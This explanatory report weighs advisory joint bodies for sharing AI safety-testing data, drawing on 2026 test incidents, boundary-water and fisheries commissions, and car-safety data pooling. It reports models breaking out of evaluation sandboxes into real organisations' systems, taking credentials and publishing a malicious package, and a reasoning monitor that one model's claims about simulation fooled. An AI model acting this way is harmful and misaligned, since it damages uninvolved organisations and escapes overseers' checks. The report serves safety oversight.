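# Advisory joint bodies for sharing AI testing data among rival developers

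## What an advisory joint body is, and what testing data it would share

An advisory joint body is a standing organisation that several parties set up to investigate shared questions and recommend what to do about them, but it cannot order anyone to act. Governments have long used such bodies for shared waters and fish stocks. The International Joint Commission, for instance, studies questions about boundary waters that Canada and the United States refer to it. In the AI version, competing developers would give a shared body the data from their safety tests. The body, with or without governments as members, would analyse the data and give advice based on it.

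Testing data means the scores, run records, test questions, methods, failures and incident reports from those safety tests. Sharing it matters most for frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable at the time. They test for abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that could hurt people who never bought the product.

### How it differs from bodies it resembles

In an advisory joint body, the parties whose own conduct is in question create the institution together, give it what they agreed in advance to share, and receive recommendations that each of them may decline. A legislature, by contrast, creates a regulator, which can compel records and follow up with orders or fines. A standards-setter, which industry or government may found, usually has no right to anyone's records, and its general rules become binding when a law or contract adopts them. An auditor examines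 one company at a time, sees what its contract or a statute allows, and gives an opinion on whether that company met a fixed criterion. Companies in one industry form a trade association to represent them, and they choose what to tell it.

An advisory joint body can have a strong right to its members' data without having any power over their conduct. Members might sign a contract that obliges them to report every serious test failure within a week, but only requires them to consider the resulting advice. Without some duty to share data, the body becomes more like a trade association. One related body, the Frontier Model Forum, is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and its exchanges are voluntary. Another is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning according to press reports of September 2026. Its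 tentative name suggests that it would set standards.

The US standards institute NIST makes a related distinction in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, for collective learning, and incident reporting as a formal one-way notice after the event, usually from a company to an authority. An advisory joint body would mainly do information sharing, and NIST warns designers against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. A developer will probably describe fewer near misses to its peers if it suspects that each description also notifies a regulator.

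### The test faults of 2026

In 2026, models from four competing developers broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. All four developers' tests came from the same contractor, Irregular, which builds and runs such environments for several developers. The environment was supposed to be sealed but had a live internet connection.

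Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a different accident. Its models had escaped a sealed test through a previously unknown software vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and on 27 July it told Irregular and the affected organisations. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI of a similar breach (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed its incident a week later, as Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its own on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. An Irregular spokesperson said all relevant labs had received notice in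 late July, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Developer | When the breaches happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January 2026 | August | September |
| OpenAI | No date given | 29 July | 4 August |
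| Meta | No date given | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Late July, by Irregular's account | 18 September |

The four developers' first disclosures spread over seven weeks, though the earliest events dated from the start of the year. The incidents did limited harm. In the one Anthropic ranked as the worst of its first three, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It had mistaken the company for the exercise's fictional target, which had the same name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Google's Gemini got into one organisation's systems by guessing a password, and into two others' by using credentials from a public repository.

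### Six kinds of testing data

Developers' testing data includes very different kinds of information, which would reveal different things if shared. The table sorts them by risk and use.

| Kind of data | What a rival could learn | What an attacker could learn | Safety value to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | How far ahead or behind it stands, perhaps that a release is near | Which model suits a given attack | Low without the test conditions |
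| Full run records | How the model reasons and uses tools, in enough detail to imitate | Working attack steps, victims' credentials | High: others can check the developer's explanation |
| Test questions | What the developer worries about, and material to train on | What the tests leave out | High while secret, since common questions make scores comparable |
| Methods for drawing out abilities | Techniques that may also improve a product | How to get full strength from a model | High: they help tell a weak model from a weak test |
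| Safeguard failures | Where a competing product is vulnerable | A way through, until someone closes it | High and urgent where others use similar safeguards |
| Incidents and near misses | Facts that could embarrass a competitor | Which kinds of system give way | High, because each developer sees few |

Other developers can learn little from headline scores alone, though these look like the easiest data to share. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulated test and reported in September that Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, against roughly 30% for two newer models. A rival could not compare its own model with those figures without the scenario, the prompt and the rule for what counted as severe. Anthropic itself was unsure how much the figures meant, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that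 the environment was simulated.

Full run records hold everything a model wrote and did during a test, including its written reasoning. They are the most revealing kind of testing data, and they let others correct mistakes. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By September it had studied the records more closely and re-run the models from chosen points with altered evidence. It withdrew much of its earlier explanation, having found that the models had discounted strong signs that the internet was real and had recklessly continued. A pool that had received only the July summary would have circulated the weaker explanation. But the full records also contain details of the organisations the models attacked, so Anthropic at first planned to release just one lightly redacted transcript.

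Test questions are no longer useful once a model has seen the answers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that OpenAI's models took evaluation answers from Hugging Face's production database during a break-in. Any store of several developers' test questions would be a target for outsiders, and perhaps for the models being tested.

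Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with methods such as switching off a product's safeguards, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. Testers also decide whether to give the model internet access. The contractor Irregular argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that threat scenarios are less realistic without it because real attackers use the internet. But Semafor reported the same month that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Scores from before and after that change do not measure the same thing.

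Sharing data on safeguard failures involves the sharpest trade-off between warning defenders and helping attackers. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the breaches and found that one set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The reasoning claimed so insistently that the model's surroundings were simulated that the monitors treated the claim as true. Developers with similar monitors need to know about this weakness, but disclosing it could also help attackers evade those monitors.

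Guidance issued on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency provides a working definition of incidents and near misses. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that stopped short of that but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an outsider induces, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page, count as instructed and fall outside the definition. A joint body that adopted the definition would have to collect those cases separately, as safeguard failures, or miss them. The guidance asks developers to share incidents and near misses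 voluntarily with two government centres, including the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, now renamed CAISSI.

### Why developers might pool it, and why they hesitate

Developers that buy from the same supplier are exposed to the same faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* treats the Irregular cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as separate model failures, which seems right as an explanation of how the models got out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* records that the company then paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, so one contractor's error also interrupted safety testing elsewhere.

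A second reason to pool data is that breaches are rare. Irregular says they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and that each of four developers holds 5,000 runs. The chance that a single developer's records contain at least one breach is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39%. For the 20,000 pooled runs, it rises to about 86%. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling, because runs that share a faulty environment are not independent, as it assumes, and because a breach in the records helps only if someone finds it.

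Developers' tests also do not match. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote of a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", and incident counts can easily mislead. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents. Google reported breaches of three websites but, in the statement Reuters carried, did not say how many runs it had checked. Nobody can compare these as rates, and a company that searches more thoroughly will tend to find more incidents and so look worse. A joint body could ask every member to report both how many runs it searched and how many breaches it found.

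That penalty for candour gives developers a reason to withhold data, and their lawyers will raise others. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, as The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported. Officials could request files given to a joint body too. Developers also worry about competition law. When Anthropic's chief executive sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety coordination, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

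The same round-up describes a cross-testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating, under which each would run its own safety tests on the other's commercial models. Both would guarantee not to retain the other's data. A pool of testing data requires someone to keep it, but under these terms even two developers willing to let a competitor test their models would not let that competitor keep their data.

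### What earlier sharing could have shown

Even if the developers had been exchanging incident reports since January, they would have had nothing to report about this fault until late July. Anthropic states that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection before its July review, and the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Irregular then notified OpenAI fairly quickly without a joint body, five days after Anthropic identified the incidents. A standing channel might have saved a few of those days.

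Members could pool their run records with a custodian, a neutral party that stores the data and controls who may use it. The January breach came three months before the next one Anthropic has dated and four months before Google's. A custodian could in principle have found it before the later two by searching every member's records for traffic to public internet addresses. In practice, the search is hard. Anthropic's first pass over its own files missed the January case, and staff found it only because they were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The wider search that followed flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look. A less sensitive record might have helped. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that a customer can later learn whether its runs passed through a faulty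 configuration.

A joint body would probably have helped most by settling what happened. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic counts a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, though the two may be counting different things. In August, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google didn't comment publicly until a month later. The Record pointed out in *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that the contractor never gave a total number of incidents.

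Outsiders also cannot compare how the models behaved, although several developers accidentally put their models in very similar situations. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, while Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Only someone with both sets of run records could tell whether this difference came from the models or the situations.

Reports about the Irregular fault would not have revealed the weakness behind OpenAI's Hugging Face accident, because that escape used a previously unknown software flaw. But OpenAI's disclosure of the accident led Anthropic to search its own files and discover an unrelated kind of accident. A scheme that shared only closely matching cases would not have led to that discovery.

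### Three questions for a designer

The designers of such a body must decide whether advice is enough when members are racing one another and may ignore it. They must also establish whether anyone can safely hold rivals' data, especially run records. If so, they must settle who joins and pays, what each member must hand over, what competition authorities will allow, and what the body may publish when readers could guess whose figures they are.

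## How advisory commissions on shared waters and fisheries were created and what they achieved

Canada and the United States have had a joint commission on their shared waters since 1905, under different names and legal bases. On pollution, it could only advise. The two governments let its 1918 proposals lapse, accepted its 1950 proposals but were slow to act on them, and in 1972 signed an agreement that followed its 1970 report. These outcomes help show when parties follow advice they are free to ignore. Two fisheries commissions, one for Pacific halibut and one for the Atlantic coast of the United States, could also only advise at first, but governments later gave legal force to their recommendations.

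### The International Waterways Commission of 1905

By the 1890s the United States and Canada were competing for water along their border. US officials wanted to divert the St. Mary River, which flows from Montana into Alberta, to irrigate farms in Montana. Canadian officials surveyed a canal of their own, hoping to establish a legal claim before the Americans dug theirs. Chicago reversed a river to carry its sewage away from Lake Michigan, and a report for the Canadian government concluded that the diversion would lower the lakes by between 12.5 and 19 centimetres. Companies on both sides wanted to draw power from Niagara Falls. *From IWC to BWT* (Whorley, 2020) traces the search for a joint body to these disputes.

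The International Waterways Commission originated in a US statute of 1902. Congress asked the president to invite Britain, which still made Canada's treaties, to join a commission with three American members and three representing Canada. The commission could investigate the boundary waters, report on them, and recommend improvements and rules. It worked from 1905 to 1915.

The commission's members disagreed at once about what they could investigate. Canada thought the statute covered every river that crossed or formed the border, while the US attorney general confined it to the Great Lakes and the St. Lawrence. Canada's prime minister, Wilfrid Laurier, told his chairman to go ahead "even in this limited way" and to keep raising the other rivers. Canada got its chance in 1906, when the US government wanted a treaty to protect Niagara Falls and the Canadian commissioners declined to recommend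 one that dealt with Niagara alone. The same year, the US secretary of state arranged for the commission to examine a power company's plan to divert water in Minnesota, outside the Great Lakes basin. In its report on that plan, the commission recommended a general treaty and a permanent commission whose consent would be required for any permanent diversion of a navigable river on the border.

The governments came close to creating a much stronger commission. In 1907 a Canadian and an American member of the commission, George Gibbons and George Clinton, drafted a treaty that would have made a joint commission the main decision-maker on a wide range of disputes. Pollution was especially contentious. According to *Great Lakes Pollution* (Jordan, 1971), the first draft of the treaty banned pollution that crossed the border and gave the commission "such police powers" as it needed to enforce the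 ban. The US secretary of state would accept a ban only if the commission had no jurisdiction over it. Senators disliked even that, and Canada reassured them that the rule would apply only in "more serious cases".

The negotiators gave the commission only an advisory role on pollution because one side had refused anything stronger, not because they thought advice was the best way to clean rivers. That matters when someone cites the commission as proof that advice works.

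### Binding approvals and advisory references

The Boundary Waters Treaty (1909) replaced the earlier body with the International Joint Commission, which began work in 1912. The US president appoints three commissioners, and the Crown appoints three on the Canadian government's recommendation. All six must declare in writing that they will act impartially. Each government pays its own commissioners, and the two split the joint expenses equally.

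The treaty sets out three procedures.

| | Article VIII | Article IX | Article X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dams, diversions and other works that change water levels or flows across the border | Any other question or dispute along the common frontier | Any question about the two countries' rights, obligations or interests |
| Who starts it | Whoever wants to build and needs approval | Either government | Both governments, with the US Senate's consent |
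| What the commission gives | A ruling, which may carry conditions | A report with conclusions and recommendations | A decision |
| If the commissioners divide evenly | Each side reports to its own government, and the governments try to agree | Each side reports to its own government | An umpire decides |

A request under Article IX is called a reference. A government states a question, and the commission investigates and reports. The governments may restrict the inquiry through the terms of the reference. Under the treaty, these reports are not decisions on the facts or the law, and they "shall in no way have the character of an arbitral award". Commissioners who disagree with the majority may submit their own report.

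The same two governments accepted binding rulings on dams but refused them on sewage. This may be partly because anyone who wants to build a dam must get the commission's permission first, while a city that already pours sewage into a river can continue without it. To stop the sewage, the commission would have had to order existing cities to spend money, and the senators who resisted the pollution clause saw it as a way of creating that kind of police power.

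The commission has the same power to gather evidence even when its conclusions are only advisory. Article XII allows it to take evidence on oath in any inquiry within its jurisdiction, and the two governments promised legislation to compel witnesses to attend. Interested parties must be given "convenient opportunity to be heard".

### The 1912 reference, which ended without a treaty

Typhoid prompted the first pollution reference. In the large cities of northern Europe, the disease killed fewer than 5 in every 100,000 people each year. *The International Joint Commission and Water Quality in the Bacterial Age* (Benidickson, 2020) reports that the rate around the Great Lakes between 1910 and 1912 ranged from 15 in Detroit to well over 100 in many towns. On 1 August 1912, the governments asked the commission where the boundary waters were polluted, how badly and why, and what could be done.

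The commissioners asked the governments whether the question covered all pollution in those waters or only pollution that crossed the border. The governments replied in November that they meant only the pollution that crossed. In its final report, the International Joint Commission (1918) called that distinction "highly technical and artificial" from a practical standpoint, because towns on the same bank were also polluting one another's water.

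The commission had no large scientific staff. It invited health officials and engineers from both countries to a conference in Buffalo in December 1912, and they advised it on where and how to sample. It then hired Allan McLaughlin of the US Public Health Service to direct the fieldwork with three experts from Ontario. Their teams took more than 18,000 samples at over 1,500 points, from the Rainy River in the west to the St. John River in the east. They published their results with a progress report in January 1914. Every municipality they investigated on the Great Lakes and the connecting rivers discharged its sewage untreated. Buffalo, with 460,000 people, released its sewage into the Niagara River, from which all the towns downstream took their drinking water.

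Working out remedies took four more years. The International Joint Commission consulted sanitary engineers, had plans drawn up for Buffalo and Detroit, and held public hearings in 1914 and 1916. At one of the Buffalo hearings, it described its duties in the case as purely investigative. But two years later, all six commissioners signed a report asking for "ample jurisdiction to regulate and prohibit" pollution of the boundary waters. Local authorities would still have built and paid for the treatment works, but the commission would have set their capacity and how well they had to run. The commissioners argued that each border community had considered only its own interests, and they saw no prospect of the communities acting together without an authority above them.

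In 1919 the governments agreed to have the commission draft a treaty, which it delivered in 1920. The draft would have let the commission investigate pollution on its own initiative but left enforcement to national law. This was less power than the commission had sought two years earlier. According to Jennifer Read's chapter in Macfarlane and Clamen's *The First Century of the International Joint Commission* (2020), the United States disliked the draft's close ties to the 1909 treaty and sent a new version in 1926. Canadian departments made only favourable comments, but they needed reminders from the commission and did not finish their review until May 1928. Communication then lapsed until the State Department revived the matter on 25 October 1929, four days before the stock market crashed.

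Chlorination fits the dates better than the Depression as an explanation, since the talks had already dragged on for nine years when the Depression began. Towns had learned to disinfect their drinking water, and in Ontario cases of water-borne typhoid fell by 20% in the mid-1920s, when most municipalities that drew on lakes and rivers adopted the method. Political pressure to clean the rivers fell too. McLaughlin had urged the towns below Buffalo to disinfect their water, telling them that they could install a temporary plant in 48 hours for less than $1,000 and that they were wasting their energy trying to change what happened upstream.

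Each town could follow the inquiry's most practical advice alone, cheaply and for its own benefit. The advice that required the two countries to act together failed, probably in part because the cheap remedy succeeded.

The inquiry also gave politicians a reason to delay a national law against sewage in navigable waters, which the Canadian senator Napoléon Belcourt was campaigning for at the time. Those who were unsure about the bill could say they were waiting for the commission's report, which was expected in 1915 but took until 1918. Benidickson leaves open whether they sincerely wanted the findings or just had a convenient excuse. The commission evidently didn't accept the excuse, since it cited governments' reluctance to act as grounds for being given the authority itself.

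### Water quality objectives without enforcement

The governments next asked about pollution in 1946, this time in the rivers that connect the Great Lakes. According to Read's chapter in Macfarlane and Clamen, bacteria levels were three to four times higher than in 1913, although most of the towns now gave their sewage basic treatment. Factories along the rivers released more than 2 billion gallons of effluent a day, compared with 750 million from towns.

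The commission's experts produced numerical water quality objectives, so that anyone could compare a stretch of river with an agreed figure. The limit for phenols, a class of industrial chemicals, was 5 parts per billion after dilution. The commission proposed to supervise compliance by notifying polluters whose discharges were objectionable and, if they did nothing, recommending action to whichever authority had jurisdiction. In November 1951 the governments accepted the objectives and authorised supervisory boards, made up mainly of the state, provincial and federal officials who had carried out the study. The commission had asked for "boards of control" but had to call them advisory boards. Read attributes this to political resistance to giving the commission more authority.

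The arrangement depended on publicity and goodwill. Jordan explains that the commission expected the national governments to put the objectives into effect, and the states and provinces to enforce standards where persuasion failed. It also thought that its constant presence and the threat of an adverse report would get most cities and factories to comply. By his account, the national governments did "little or nothing" through legislation, the states and provinces were reluctant to set specific standards or pay for enforcement, and neither industry nor municipalities spent the necessary money. Meaningful laws took more than a decade to appear.

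The International Joint Commission gave a more favourable account in *Pollution of Lake Erie, Lake Ontario and the International Section* (1970), describing progress by individual communities and industries as "fairly good". Eight years after the governments approved the objectives, industry's daily discharge of phenols had fallen from 13,000 pounds to 2,500, and that of cyanides from 9,000 to 4,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with Jordan's claim that industry took no steps, unless he meant only the first few years. However, the commission was reporting on its own programme, and the figures do not show how much its letters and boards contributed. In 1967 and 1968 its boards still found parts of the Niagara and Detroit rivers that failed the objectives. Advice backed by regular measurement seems to have brought slow and incomplete improvement.

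### The 1964 reference, step by step

The next reference shows the procedure at its most developed. Except where another source is named, the details come from the commission's 1970 report.

1. In October 1964 the governments asked whether pollution on either side of Lake Erie, Lake Ontario and the international section of the St. Lawrence was injuring, or was likely to injure, health or property on the other side. If so, they wanted to know its extent, causes and locations, which remedies would be most practical, and what these would cost.
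2. On 2 December the commission set up two joint technical boards, one for each lake, with the St. Lawrence assigned to the Lake Ontario board. It appointed senior scientists and engineers from federal departments in both countries, from Ontario's water agency and from agencies in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and New York.
3. The boards first gathered what existing agencies already knew. The United States had begun its own survey of Lake Erie in 1963 and gave the boards its data. Canadian agencies expanded their work to match, under a programme that the commission approved. The boards sent ten progress reports, one every six months.
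4. The commission did not wait for the studies to finish. In December 1965 it warned the governments that Lake Erie was deteriorating faster and faster, and that nutrients, phosphorus among them, were the cause. It recommended that they have as much phosphorus as possible removed from municipal and industrial waste.
5. In March 1969, after an oil spill off California, the governments added an urgent question about drilling in Lake Erie. A committee of the Lake Erie board consulted the responsible agencies, and the board reported within six months.
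6. The commission published the boards' summary report in October 1969, before it held hearings. People could therefore respond to the evidence itself when the commissioners sat in eight cities between December and February. In April 1970 the commission sent a further interim report with six recommendations on oil, nutrients and pollution from vessels.
7. The final report went to the governments in December 1970, and they released it on 14 January 1971, according to Jordan. The commission found serious pollution from both sides and proposed new water quality objectives and a more active role for itself.
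8. On 15 April 1972, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, and President Richard Nixon signed the Great Lakes Water Quality Agreement.

The agreement committed the countries to reducing phosphorus in the lower lakes. It also set general aims for water quality and specific limits for individual substances. The negotiators expected the science to change, so they put the limits in an annex that the governments would revisit periodically. The commission's task was to collect and analyse data, judge whether the governments' programmes were working, and advise on those that fell short. The agreement gave it no power to regulate. It could also publish a special report on any water quality problem in the Great Lakes and no longer had to wait for a government to ask, an arrangement Read calls a "standing reference". The 1920 draft had contained the same idea.

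### Why one reference produced an agreement and the other did not

Both inquiries took about six years, relied on officials borrowed from the agencies concerned, and held hearings along the border, so neither speed nor expertise explains the difference. The commission did give usable advice sooner in the 1960s inquiry, about 14 months after receiving the question, while the 1914 progress report had mostly described the problem.

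The problem had also changed. Phosphorus feeds algae, which use up the water's oxygen when they die and decay. Towns could not avoid joint action by treating their tap water, as they had with chlorine. Jordan describes growing public concern about the lakes in the years before the report, and the signing came, as Read puts it, in the shadow of the first Earth Day.

The governments had less to give up in 1972. The commission's 1918 proposal would have made it a regulator, and even its milder 1920 draft needed a treaty. The 1972 document is an executive agreement, which the US Senate did not have to ratify, and it left all regulation to the governments. This explanation is plausible but limited, because Canadian departments had no objection to the 1926 draft. They were in no hurry, and neither government pushed the other.

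By 1964, officials on both sides had also worked together for nearly two decades. Read cites A. E. Berry of Ontario, who served on the study board of the 1940s and on the advisory boards that followed, then came out of retirement to advise on the 1964 inquiry. People who sat on or worked with the first board under the 1972 agreement told researchers that it succeeded because its members were senior enough to commit their agencies, had good technical support and cared about the lakes as a whole. Participants may remember their own work kindly, but a senior official who helps write a recommendation can then return to an agency able to carry it out.

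Two cases are too few to separate these causes. Urgency seems the most important, because it was clearly missing in the 1920s, when the commission had sound evidence and a draft that both governments said they could accept. The commission could supply evidence and wording, but it could not make the governments care. Its groundwork still mattered, because when they did care, in 1972, they based much of the text on ideas it had first proposed after 1918 and 1946.

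Read also judges that the treaty and its institutions improved relations between the two countries' water managers, but better relations alone do not show how much cleaner the lakes became.

### Pacific halibut

Fish stocks raise a different problem, because much of the evidence belongs to the people competing for the catch. By the early 1920s, Canadian and American boats had depleted the older halibut grounds off the Pacific coast. Under a 1923 convention, the two countries closed the fishery for three months each winter and created a commission, now called the International Pacific Halibut Commission, to study the fish and recommend further measures.

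Total landings were a poor guide to the state of the stock, since boats could keep them up by sailing further and setting more gear. The commission's scientists needed to know how much fish came up for a given amount of gear:

catch per unit of effort = weight of fish caught ÷ amount of gear set

If a fleet sets twice as much gear to land the same weight of fish, its catch per unit of gear has halved, and the fish are probably scarcer. The scientists could calculate this rate only from skippers' logbooks, which recorded where each boat had fished, how much gear it had used and what it had caught. A skipper had good reason to hide his logbook, because competitors could use it to find his best grounds. The commission keeps individual logbooks confidential and publishes catch rates for whole areas.

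The logbooks showed a steep decline on the older grounds. The winter closure had not stopped it, because boats could fish harder during the rest of the year. Further limits needed new action by both governments. No skipper gained by holding back alone, because others would catch the fish he left. In 1928 the commission asked for the power to make rules itself. A new convention in 1930 let it divide the coast into areas and limit the catch in each, subject to the two governments' approval.

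The change came seven years after the first convention. Sharing data had let everyone see the decline, but it did not remove each boat's reason to keep fishing.

### The Atlantic states

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission began as an agreement among US states, which Congress approved in 1942. Each member state sends three commissioners: the head of its marine fisheries agency, a legislator, and an appointee of the governor. The commission studied fish that migrate along the coast and recommended measures to the states, which were free to ignore them.

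The weakness of this arrangement became clear when the striped bass stock collapsed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A state that cut its own catch had no assurance that its neighbours would do the same. In 1984 Congress passed a law that allowed the federal government to close the striped bass fishery in any state that failed to follow the commission's plan. The Atlantic Coastal Fisheries Cooperative Management Act of 1993 extended this approach to the commission's other coastal plans. If the commission finds that a state has not complied, the US secretary of commerce reviews the finding and can close the fishery in that state's waters.

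The commission still has no police or courts. Its members write the plan, and an outside authority imposes consequences for ignoring it. The states relied on advice alone for more than four decades before Congress introduced those consequences for striped bass, and for more than five decades before it extended them to the other fisheries.

### How far the comparison with testing data holds

All these bodies gave their member governments equal representation. The water commission relied on experts from its members' own agencies, which saved money and gave those agencies a stake in the findings. All the bodies also came to need more than the power to advise. The International Waterways Commission recommended a permanent successor with a power of consent, and the International Joint Commission asked to regulate pollution. The halibut commission gained regulatory power, and the Atlantic commission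 gained federal backing. Anyone proposing an advisory body for AI should therefore expect pressure to strengthen it and should specify in advance how its members would make decisions.

The analogy with water is weakest on who can take measurements. In 1913 a scientist could collect water from the Niagara River by boat and count the bacteria without Buffalo's cooperation, and the city could not prevent it. The commission's experts mostly avoided sampling at sewer outlets because they wanted to know the condition of the open water. Only AI developers and the contractors they hire hold testing data. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model after its release, but these do not reveal what happened during the developer's tests or how an unreleased model behaves. Harm was also more visible on the Niagara, where people who drank the water fell ill and health officials counted the deaths. The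 two break-in victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

A second difference is who the members are. Governments created the International Joint Commission, and they had authority over the cities and factories that caused the pollution. A body made up only of AI developers would be more like a commission that Buffalo and Detroit had set up to study their own sewage. That may be better than no commission, but the 1918 report describes communities that looked only to their own interests, which gives little reason to expect much from such a body. The fisheries bodies are structured like the water commission, with fishers supplying the records and governments holding the seats. These precedents therefore offer more support for a joint body that includes governments than for one that rivals run by themselves.

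Geography also held the parties together. Canada and the United States can end the 1909 treaty with a year's notice, but they would still share the Great Lakes. An AI developer, however, can leave a voluntary body and keep its data, and a new competitor may never join. Developers may also replace their models several times in one year, while a six-year inquiry can still be useful for managing a lake. An AI body would therefore have to send urgent findings ahead of its final report, as the commission did in 1965.

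Fishers' logbooks are a closer match to AI testing data. They are private records that competitors create in their ordinary business, they would help a rival who saw them, and they are most useful to everyone when combined. Halibut skippers gave theirs to a commission that was not a commercial competitor. But the commission had two advantages that an AI body would lack. Buyers weighed the fish at the dock, so scientists could check a logbook against an independent figure, whereas nobody outside a developer measures its test runs. The fleet also had enough boats that an area's average revealed little about any one of them, while an average across only a handful of frontier developers may reveal a good deal. Airlines and car makers offer another comparison, since competing firms also hold their safety records.

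## How competing firms in other industries pool safety data

Competing carmakers and airlines in the United States give safety data to a neutral organisation that analyses it for them. US nuclear operators, who compete less, let their own institute inspect and grade their plants. None of these programmes can order a member to change anything. They differ in how embarrassing the data is to the firm that supplies it. This matters for AI because a developer's most useful records are often of its own failures.

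### The carmakers' partnership

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) studies car features that brake or steer for the driver. Its members are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and eleven carmakers, including Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the data and analyses it.

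According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, carmakers began talks with NHTSA and MITRE in 2017 about adapting an aviation programme, and formed PARTS the next year. Every member, including NHTSA, has one vote, and decisions need everyone's agreement. Members can leave at any time. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, provides all the funding. Kolly, Teicher and colleagues, in *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, put MITRE's contract for the two years from September 2020 at $2.1 million, though carmakers also contribute staff time.

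For every vehicle in a study, each carmaker gives MITRE the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code unique to that vehicle, along with the safety features fitted at the factory, the build and sale dates, and whether the vehicle went to a fleet. NHTSA supplies police crash reports. Some early contributions were more sensitive. Kolly and Czapp's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS)* lists 4 million warranty records among the data transferred in the first phase, when there were six carmakers.

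In return, all members receive aggregate results, partly through interactive dashboards, and each carmaker gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average (PARTS, *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety*, 2025). Because NHTSA can order recalls and seek fines, it never sees a carmaker's data or private benchmark. Kolly and Czapp set out principles that prohibit competitive aims and any punitive use of the data or results.

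*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, describes a legally binding charter and data agreements that specify the permitted uses. MITRE keeps the pooled records hidden from every member and produces a result only if at least three carmakers contributed data to it.

### How MITRE matches vehicles to crashes

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) gives the fullest description of the method. Nine of the eleven carmakers supplied data for it.

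1. MITRE works with each carmaker to translate its names for safety features into standard definitions.
2. It converts the police reports of 16 states into common codes. Some states record the point of impact as a position on a clock face and others write phrases such as "right rear bumper", so MITRE maps both to the same category.
3. It joins the two sets of records by VIN. The carmakers had listed 98 million vehicles, and the police had recorded 21.2 million crashes involving 36.8 million vehicles. The match produced 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes, of which 2.1 million had been in the kinds of crash under study.
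4. Its analysts compare vehicles that have a feature with vehicles that lack it.

The last step is difficult because the analysts did not know how far each vehicle had been driven. A car that spends more time on the road will have more crashes of every kind. PARTS therefore uses crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a rough measure of its time in traffic, since a car's own automatic brakes should not affect how often other drivers run into it. Statisticians call this method quasi-induced exposure:

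odds ratio = (striking ÷ struck, for cars with the feature) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, for cars without it)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

Among cars with automatic emergency braking, 115,248 had hit the vehicle in front and 364,432 had been hit from behind, a ratio of 0.316. Among cars without it, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.756. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.418, which suggests that automatic braking prevented about 58% of crashes into the vehicle in front.

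That figure is too high because cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes in general. PARTS used a regression to adjust for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicles, and made a further correction for models from 2020 onwards, few of which lack the feature. These adjustments lowered the estimate to 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%).

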